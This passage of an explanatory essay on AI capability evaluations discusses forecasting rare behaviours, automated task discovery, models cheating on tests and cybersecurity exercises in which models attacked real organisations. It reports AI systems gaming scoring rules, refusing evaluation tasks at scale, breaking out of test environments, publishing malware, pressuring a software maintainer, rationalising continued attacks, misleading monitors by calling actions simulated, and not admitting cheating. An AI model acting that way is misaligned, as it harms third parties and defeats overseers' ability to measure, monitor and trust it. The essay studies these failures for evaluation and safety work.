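
$$-\log Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k},$$

where $c$ and $k$ are positive numbers estimated from the ten highest probabilities in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

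Suppose one test prompt in 10 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$, one in 100 has at least $10^{-4}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-2}$. The exponent halves each time the prompts become ten times rarer. The forecast is therefore $10^{-1}$, or 10%, for the worst prompt in 10,000 and $10^{-0.5}$, or about 32%, for the worst in 100,000. If the same pattern holds for all prompts, a test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would have a 94% chance of producing no bad replies. Running the model on 100,000 prompts would almost certainly produce at least one, and about six on average.

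In one experiment, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The prompts told the model to help with sales, medicine or other work, and gave it various personalities. The researchers then asked questions with two possible answers, one of which would increase the model's power, keep it from being shut down or copy it elsewhere. They could read the probability of each answer directly from the model, without sampling thousands of replies.

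They used tests of 100 to 1,000 system prompts to forecast the highest probability of the bad answer that any of 10,000 to 90,000 system prompts would produce. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method fitted to the whole test. Developers most need a forecast when no system prompt in the test has made the bad answer more likely than the good one. For those questions the advantage over the simpler method was small, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18. Forecasts of how often a system prompt would bring out a bad answer were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the simpler method.

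Choosing an action on a multiple-choice question also differs from taking it, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. Their forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, while a popular model may receive billions. A forecast based on ten points can change a lot with the choice of test prompts.

The method also assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source. Attackers who change their prompts after each refusal would break this assumption. A password-locked model would defeat the forecast even if the source stayed the same, because the probability of the behaviour might be tiny and follow a neat curve across ordinary prompts, yet be near 1 for the prompt containing the password. Somebody also has to name a behaviour before anyone can measure its probability, so these forecasts can't warn of one nobody has imagined.

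### The limits of the models that do the searching

Lu, Hu and Clune hope their method can find "unknown unknowns", the tasks that benchmark authors don't think to include. The method removes the need for a person to write each task, but what it can find still depends on the model that proposes tasks, the filter that decides which to keep, and the judge that scores them.

The choice of proposing model strongly affects which tasks are found. When Lu, Hu and Clune replaced GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist and kept GPT-4o as the subject, they got 2,873 families in 46 clusters. Many of the tasks, such as designing a language for an underwater species that navigates by echo, were far from anything GPT-4o had proposed for testing itself. Claude's proposals also repeated some themes. Nine of the 46 cluster names contain the word "quantum", including one for quantum-inspired music,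 so the larger number of clusters doesn't necessarily mean that Claude found more abilities.

Three shorter searches with GPT-4o as both scientist and subject produced similar spreads of tasks. Lu, Hu and Clune interpret this as a stable "capability signature" of the subject, but the scientist was also the same in all three searches. When they kept GPT-4o as the scientist and tested the much weaker Llama3-8B, the broad categories were again similar, which suggests that the signature comes at least partly from the scientist. They recommend using several scientist models. This should help to the extent that the models overlook different tasks, but models trained on much the same text may overlook some of the same ones.

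Bloom's results also depend on which models are used to run it. When Gupta and colleagues asked several models to write politically charged questions, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. The model that acts out the scenarios also mattered. In one test, a model had been altered to grow steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. It scored about six points higher than the ordinary model when Claude Opus 4.1 ran the conversations, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 did. A researcher who used only GPT-5 could have concluded that the altered model barely had the habit.

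To keep the comparison consistent, Lu, Hu and Clune used GPT-4o as the filter that decided what was "interestingly new", whichever model was the scientist. Every search would therefore have dropped any kind of novelty that GPT-4o didn't recognise. They then had to find the surprising results among more than a thousand. Survey respondents called 37% of the tasks surprising, which was too many to be useful, and GPT-4o's guesses about what would surprise people were often wrong, so the researchers chose the highlights by hand.

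Some of those highlights are doubtful. One is GPT-4o's description of a solid object based on three views of it, which the paper presents as a surprising success. Read literally, the front view is 7 units high (a 4-unit square with a 3-unit triangle on top) but the side view is only 5, so no object fits both. GPT-4o described a plain pyramid, which would look like a triangle from the front. Another is a logic puzzle about five houses, which the paper describes as a new variant with 17 clues. The version in its appendix has 15, and they match the zebra puzzle that *Life International* published in 1962, so GPT-4o may well have seen the solution during training.

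The judge also failed some correct answers, such as GPT-4o's solutions of 1 and −2.5 for $2x^2 + 3x - 5 = 0$. A developer who trusted that verdict would have recorded a weakness the model didn't have. Mistakes like this are easy to catch in algebra, where a program can check the answer, but harder to catch when the task is to design an alien language.

The search tested only short written tasks, with at most 1,000 tokens per reply and no tools. An ability that takes hours of work or hundreds of steps would have looked like a failure, or the scientist would have simplified the task until it fitted. Larger budgets and better scaffolds would reveal more, but would also raise the cost of each proposal well above ten cents. It would be cheaper to use the search in this short form to find promising tasks, then have people build proper tests for the few that matter most.

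## Unplanned behaviour during a test

A fixed test can elicit behaviour that its author did not intend to measure. The people running the test may not notice, because the score records only whether each result satisfied the scoring rule, and a program can do that in a way nobody considered when writing the rule.

Researchers who evolve computer programs have shared stories of unplanned behaviour during tests for decades. They generate many variants of a program, score each one, and make new variants from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes GenProg, which repairs faulty software in this way. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, along with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has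 no numbers out of order.

In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched some target files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, though they were plainly still broken. One variant had deleted the target files, which caused the scoring code to give full marks to that variant and all its peers.

### Exploiting the scoring rule

Language models find loopholes too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, which doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive. AISI looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system. Every model it checked had tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted. Common methods included searching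 the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer.

The Decoder lists rates of attempted cheating for five models, ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. These figures count detected attempts, successful or not, and AISI treats them as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some. AISI also reads the transcripts behind its published scores and believes cheating hasn't inflated any of them. It found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, though five models are too few to rule one out.

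Test authors can repair tasks that are easy to game. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* removed 15 of the 170 tasks in its software suite and updated another 53. The usual reasons were a confusing description, a scoring mistake, or an easy way to get marks without doing the work, though METR doesn't say how many tasks had each problem. Thirteen of the updates changed only the estimate of how long a person would need, so METR dropped or redefined 55 tasks, about a third of the original suite.

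### One set of runs, three scores

Five months later, METR (2026) ran the repaired suite on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, rather than the 80% that AISI uses. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the runs that involved cheating.

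| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the suite's reliable range |

The figures can differ so much because they depend on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves three properly, fails three and cheats on four. Its score is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. With the loophole closed, its score would be somewhere from 30% to 70%, depending on how many of the four tasks it could solve. Leaving those tasks out gives three out of six, or 50%, but this assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard. In METR's case, leaving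 out the cheating attempts also removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants to know whether the model will do the job as asked, but it can understate the model's capabilities, which could lead an assessor to underestimate the danger. METR judged the danger from other benchmark scores provided by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change any of its conclusions.

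The runs that spoiled the measurement are still evidence of a different ability, because a model that extracts hidden source code has shown that it can find and use a weakness in its environment. METR's suite wasn't meant to test this, but the transcript shows the steps, so the model is unlikely to have succeeded by guessing. This evidence applies to that model in that environment and doesn't show how the model would do against a well-defended system.

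The transcripts may also be evidence of a propensity, since METR's tasks required a solution within the rules and the model repeatedly broke them. METR warns, however, that the amount of cheating can depend on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task, so it observed a tendency under only one set of instructions. Failed attempts are also evidence of propensity, although they are poor evidence of ability. When a configuration error made one AISI test impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service in a failed attempt to get into AISI's own testing systems.

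### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several testers found that models had acted against real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, and a much fuller assessment that added a fourth incident in September.

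Anthropic's incidents involved seven runs by four Claude models, with each run lasting 10 to 34 hours. All the exercises came from one outside partner. In each, the model was told to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. As is standard in such tests, Anthropic ran the models without the cybersecurity safeguards its released models have.

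Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all probably run by security companies that scan new software, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret on its intended target, came across a real company with nearly the same name, downloaded that company's user data and deleted records. An internal research model got into one outside system and stopped when it realised the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible. It tried to give up eight times in all, but a fault in the setup kept the run going, and the model broke into a third party's machine.

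The Mythos 5 run ended when the session timed out, and the Opus 4.6 run ended when the model ran out of tokens. Both would presumably look like ordinary failures on a score sheet.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident among them in August, while collecting material for an independent investigation by METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious.

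AISI's case differed because the testers had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and AISI stopped every run within about an hour. It then reviewed all the runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. A second testing firm reported similar incidents on the day AISI published, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

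AISI partly blames its own setup. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mostly to operational failures. The models had written in their reasoning that the internet was simulated, and Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real targets because they believed this. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written.

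Anthropic took each piece of output that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed it, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but something about the situation led it to interpret them differently.

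Anthropic also edited the evidence and replayed the run from chosen points. When stronger signs that the internet was real were added just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious software, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If it had been going ahead because it mistakenly believed the target wasn't real, weakening that belief should have made it do so less often. An explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the original plan in every replay, but in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

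Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It already said that its target was a real company, but assumed the company had agreed to take part. In replays, it took some action against the real system about 69% of the time, and a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. A notice on the system forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions were read-only. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero. A fix that worked for one model might therefore not work for the other, even though both had attacked real companies.

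Anthropic now describes the problem as recklessness in pursuit of the task combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. The replays support this, but Anthropic acknowledges that the model may partly be continuing a pattern, because each replay starts with a transcript that already contains its earlier misbehaviour. AISI was less committal about its own incident, saying in August that it couldn't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

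### What a single event supports

One incident is enough to show that something is possible. Mythos 5 carried out a long series of steps against real systems, and outside computers installed its software. Any claim that it can do this has to state that it worked for many hours, with an open connection and no safeguards.

An isolated event is very weak evidence of how often a behaviour occurs. GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside its limits in one of its 35 runs at AISI. Even if those runs were independent, the 95% interval for the rate of this behaviour would be about 0.07% to 15%.

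The 19 actions AISI reported may well not have been independent. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent, so counting them as 19 separate events, or even as 10, would exaggerate the evidence. Dividing Anthropic's four incidents by 481 million transcripts would be just as misleading in the other direction, because the vast majority of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had no chance to do anything similar.

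A single instance of good behaviour needs the same caution. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's July statement that the behaviour it most wanted to see was a model recognising a real target and stopping without being prompted. The internal research model did that, but when Anthropic later replayed the moment, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time. This result supports Anthropic's July warning that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

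### What replication adds

To measure how common the behaviour is, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. An auditor model simulated the environment, much as in Petri. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The original incident was therefore not a one-off, and the newer models seem better, though far from safe.

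The percentages apply only to the simulation. The auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often a model in ordinary use would face an impossible task with an open route around it. In every harmful run, the model had also described the surroundings or the people in them as fake, and this time it was right. Better statistics can't remove this difference from the original event, since the replication was safe enough to run 150 times only because it was a simulation.

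Changing the scenario also changed which model looked worst. Anthropic wrote a second set of tasks, on ordinary software work, that a model could complete only by probing or breaking through the boundary of its test environment.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the cybersecurity exercise | Attempt to cross the boundary in software work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
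| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 in a caption as the model most likely to try to get out, but Sonnet 4.6 is higher in the accompanying chart. Someone who ran only one of these scenarios could easily mistake the result for a general ranking of the models' recklessness.

In a third scenario, based on the incident OpenAI had disclosed, none of the eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit scoring rules carried it out in 38% of runs. This suggests that a habit of gaming tests can lead to more serious misconduct, so a cheating attempt may be worth investigating even if it affects only a few marks. Other testers have begun similar work. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more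 often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### Reading transcripts

A transcript records the instructions, the model's messages and visible reasoning, the commands it ran and their results. In October 2025, AISI published an analysis of 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which had attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Staff first read a sample of failed attempts to look for odd behaviour. They then measured simple features, such as length and number of commands, across the whole set and searched for particular phrases. Finally, they had a language model label the messages in a smaller selection of transcripts.

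The most serious discovery was that one model had refused to take part in at least 30% of its attempts. It submitted its refusals through the answer tool, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scoring program recorded the refusals as wrong answers, so the pass rate made the model look incapable. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the model was able to solve those tasks, so the score may have been too low.

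Other models started work and then gave up. One wrote a long farewell that began "My dearest friend" and said the obstacles were insurmountable. AISI didn't establish whether a better prompt would have kept these models working. It also read the sample without a strict procedure, and for the main analysis assumed the labelling model's labels were correct.

Testers cannot read millions of transcripts by hand, so they increasingly rely on AI to do it. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, has built AI tools to find cheating in its own tests. But the reviewing model can be misled. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the actions as allowed. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, commands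 and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Models in AISI's July study didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked afterwards, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

### Side effects and repaired tests

Testers can also record what changes outside the task, such as network traffic, new accounts or altered files. These records don't depend on the model's description of its own behaviour. Security alerts revealed both AISI's July incident and the earlier attempt to get into its testing systems. But the July alert came from general security monitoring, after agents had been misbehaving for up to three days. AISI is now adding monitors that can block an action while a test is running. Network logs would also not show a model reading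 an answer file on its own machine.

Once testers know about a loophole, they can close it and run the test again. In the ten-task example, rerunning the four tasks on which the model cheated would show where between 30% and 70% its honest score lies. Older models need retesting too, because their scores came from a different test. When METR revised its suite in January, it retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured. The estimated time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, although new tasks and chance account for part of these changes.

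Closing one loophole may expose another. Lehman and colleagues describe how the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that copied faster than their parents. The programs evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying during the test. Ofria then made the test inputs match those of the normal environment, and the programs evolved to randomise whether they did the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test and copied faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking each program's copying rate in the normal environment and removing any that outpaced its ancestors.

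## Turning test results into claims and decisions

Developers usually decide in advance which abilities would call for stronger safeguards, such as being able to help design a biological weapon, and use tests to decide whether a new model has reached that threshold. A few well-checked successes can show that it has, and later discoveries won't change that result. The claim that a model has not reached the threshold has to cover everything users might try, including methods nobody has invented yet, so a new method can make the claim false even if the model hasn't changed.

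Often the tests settle neither claim, and the developer still has to choose. Suppose strong safeguards would cost $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss if the model had the dangerous ability. They are worth the money whenever the chance of that is above

$$\frac{1}{50} = 2\%.$$

In the earlier proxy-task example, the model's failure lowered the chance that it had the ability from 20% to 3.4%. The model very probably lacks the ability, but the developer should still pay for the safeguards. Nobody can price a terrorist attack this precisely, but the same reasoning applies whenever missing a danger would do far more harm than guarding against one that isn't there.

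OpenAI took a similar approach before it released GPT-6 Astra. It announced that it had scaled up its testing of safeguards because preliminary tests couldn't rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its safety policy. OpenAI had not shown that the model was at that level.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks developers to plan for what their tests may miss. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. EU law currently presumes that a model has the relevant "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Three provisions deal with the gap between a test result and what a model can do:

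- Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours alongside the planned evaluations.
- Appendix 3.2 requires strong elicitation, at least as good as the people who might misuse the model could realistically manage.
- Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin when the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for under-elicitation, among other things.

A planned test can produce the kind of surprise that Measure 3.2 covers. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks on known software flaws. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. A table of scores on known flaws would omit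 this result, even though finding unknown flaws is part of OpenAI's definition of "Critical".

The Code doesn't give a figure for the safety margin, but a developer could base one on its own record. Suppose the threshold is solving 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the developer has found that better scaffolds raised its earlier models' scores by up to 15 points in the six months after release. If a new model solves 38%, adding 15 points gives 53%, so the developer should treat the model as having reached the threshold. A model that solves 30% would still be below the threshold, at 45% with the margin added.

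According to the European Commission, the Code is voluntary and adds nothing to the legal obligations in the EU's AI Act. Following it gives developers a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't follow it must satisfy the Act another way. For the first year, the Commission's AI Office promised not to penalise signatories that were still putting their commitments into practice. That period ended on 2 August 2026, the date the Commission set to start fining developers of general-purpose models that breach the Act. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

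### Test teams that stand in for attackers

The elicitation requirement in Appendix 3.2 resembles an idea from Redwood Research, which calls a test team a *bounding adversary* if it is at least as dangerous as the people it represents. In its earlier example, 100 contractors stand in for lone terrorists, provided they also have at least as much time and equipment. The developer only has to know how the two groups compare, not the model's full ability.

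Researchers can also test one model to estimate the risk from another. Suppose a developer wants to use an AI system to write code but worries that it might insert backdoors, which are hidden ways into the software. Redwood Research describes an experiment in which researchers prompted models to insert as many backdoors as they could while safeguards tried to catch them. The researchers then estimated how many backdoors might get through in actual use. The estimate is cautious only if the prompted model attacks at least as well as the model in actual use would if it chose to attack.

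Both comparisons weaken when methods improve. Suppose the contractors fail in January, and in June someone publishes a scaffold that makes the model much better at long tasks. A terrorist could then use a scaffold the contractors didn't have. Redwood Research suggests treating the January result as valid only for January's conditions and repeating the test as scaffolds and training methods advance. The safety margin then has to cover only the improvement expected before the next test. If better methods add about two points a month, a developer that retests every six months needs a margin of 12 points, and one that retests monthly needs two. Improvement is rarely that steady, so it would also make sense to retest whenever someone publishes a major new method.

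Retesting helps most when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because it can add safeguards or withdraw the model if a later test goes badly. A developer that has published the weights can still retest the model but can't recall the copies. It would also need a bounding adversary, meaning a test team as capable as everyone who might later work on the model. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble one for the whole machine-learning research community.

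### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating

In December 2026 AISI published results that support a "Critical" rating for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A model meets OpenAI's definition of "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the definition if it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

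AISI's results mostly concern the second. Its test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional research company. Earlier AISI networks contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but this one did not, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Each model began on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems. It had to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research department.

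Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the test network, and its chief executive said the institute had expected it to remain unbeaten for much longer.

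Twelve successes in twelve independent runs support a success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. But all of them were on one network, so this figure says nothing about how often the model would get into a different one. Moving from the result to the rating takes several assumptions:

- Zero Energy counts as a well-defended target. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several reasons for doubt. The network had automated protection but no security staff, AISI had turned off one important Windows defence for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates.
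- The attack was complete enough. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.
- The strategies were new. AISI says the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it hadn't seen on its earlier networks.
- Success here tells us something about real organisations. The simulated network was small and had no real users or cloud services, and the models' goal was narrow.

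The router mistake seems the most serious of these problems, since OpenAI's definition requires an attack carried out from start to finish. The models still had to get from the internal services to the administrator's password without a planted route, so the result remains strong evidence of unusual ability. But if AISI repeated the test with the router fixed, the new result would be better evidence for the rating.

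None of these assumptions requires AISI to have elicited the models' best performance. AISI points out that better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. That possibility doesn't affect a claim that the models have reached the threshold, but it would seriously weaken a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol can't solve Zero Energy.

An earlier outside test of GPT-6 Astra would have been a poor basis for claiming that the model lacked a capability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in a set based on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Those challenges differ from Zero Energy, so the two results don't conflict, but anyone who had concluded from the "Elite" score that GPT-6 Astra was safely short of "Critical" would have had to revise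 that view.

### Anthropic's biology judgement

A month before AISI's report, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In a review of the same judgement about the previous model, MCNAIR describes a model that crosses CB-2 as one that lets a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a *novel* weapon.

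Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which people worked with the model on two scientific scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. These were presumably safer stand-ins for weapons work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests.

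Some of the figures look alarming, but they are estimates and opinions, not a comparison with a group that worked without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Participants worked for 16 hours with the model, so the estimate implies a speed-up of about seven and a half times if a working day is eight hours. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within that time without the model.

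However, no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one came from a team of bacteriophage experts. Anthropic found that the model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data but had poor judgement. It cited work that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its minor variations were. Producing an unworkable plan seven times as fast doesn't bring a team much closer to a weapon, so Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable if the feasibility scores are right.

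The conclusion depends on more than those scores, however:

- Any model that had crossed CB-2 would have done better in these two scenarios.
- The participants could get nearly as much from the model as a well-resourced weapons team could. This is doubtful, since such a team could work for months.
- Practical problems hid little of the model's ability. Teams reported significant trouble with the product and its tools, which a determined group might fix.
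- The graders would have recognised a workable plan.
- The model did not hold back.
- Users won't find much better methods before Anthropic tests again, and nobody will steal the weights.

The modest improvement over earlier models is some evidence that Mythos 5.2 did not deliberately underperform. Redwood Research notes that a model doing so might have difficulty matching the trend set by its predecessors, but adds that the trends for many abilities are too irregular for this check to be very informative. The trend is not evidence for the second assumption, because short exercises could underestimate every model in the series.

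Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't crossed CB-2 but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have shown that it had. Without a stated figure, each model can look only slightly more capable than the one before, and the company may never find an obvious place to stop. Mowshowitz also doubts that such an exercise would reveal a sudden jump in advance. The objection about the missing figure is fair, because if Anthropic had said beforehand that, say, two reports scoring 6 out of 10 would trigger the threshold, outsiders could see how much room was left and argue about whether 6 was too high.

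A stated threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the company's thresholds for novel weapons and for automating AI research. Anyone comparing judgements about different models therefore has to check that the threshold was defined the same way for each. Mowshowitz disputes the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. A METR report had recently estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic to about 1.9 times its normal pace, and possibly up to three times.

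Anthropic kept its precautions despite its biology finding. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public can use Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. These restrictions make a mistake about CB-2 less dangerous, provided the safeguards work and Anthropic checks applicants carefully.

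### Can tests set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that success on a test gives a lower limit on what a model can do, but no established method tells evaluators whether they have brought out its full ability. Their best example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, in one test of exploiting software flaws. With a new scaffold, the same model succeeded with 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. A 15-point safety margin would not have covered either increase.

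Models can also learn from the text they read while working. A model that narrowly fails at every step of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills partway through, so testing each skill separately could make the model look safe when it isn't.

The usual reply is to narrow the claim. For example, a developer could claim that no small group using published methods and the company's own service will get a working weapon design before the next test, three months away. It doesn't need to show that nobody could ever get a dangerous result from the model. A safety margin covers some of the ability that testers missed, and the developer can renew the claim by retesting as methods improve. Monitoring can catch users who get further than the testers did. Redwood Research's argument about contractors and terrorists supports this kind of claim.

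Barnett and Thiergart agree that tests could in principle assess whether people can misuse an existing model, as long as the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. Evaluators can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it. But in 2024 the two researchers thought it extremely likely that tests were missing important threats or failing to bring out models' abilities. They also warned that government attackers might match the evaluators, and that evaluators would lose their advantage if the model's weights were stolen.

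Much of this disagreement is about whether evaluators are ahead. Developers could gather evidence on that by recording how often outsiders get a released model to do something the company had concluded it couldn't do. If outsiders had disproved two of a company's last ten such claims, its next one would not warrant 99% confidence. The record would miss attackers who keep their methods secret, so it could more easily show that testing was poor than that it was good.

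The reply works less well for a model that might act on its own. Barnett and Thiergart argue that such a model might make better use of its abilities than any human tester, so a team of contractors can't substitute for it. Fine-tuning may not help either, because nobody can write demonstrations of an attack that no human has thought of. Testing only after training is finished may also be too late, since a dangerous model could cause harm while the company is still using it internally.

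Precursor abilities may give no warning, because a single advance could produce both the precursor and the dangerous ability at the same time. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that test results can mark the latest point at which a developer must act, but they think waiting until then would be a mistake.

Margins, retesting and monitoring make limited claims usable, mainly claims about people misusing a model that its developer hosts and can withdraw. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw the model. To support claims about models acting independently, the developer would need evidence from outside capability testing, such as reliable knowledge of the model's goals. Barnett and Thiergart say researchers lack even a theoretical approach to measuring those goals.

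### Disclosure and outside access

Outsiders can judge a claim that a model lacks a capability only if they know how hard the testers tried to elicit it. AISI's disclosures about Zero Energy are a good example. Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI also described its router mistake and the defences it had turned off. McFadyen and colleagues found that many published results don't even state a token limit.

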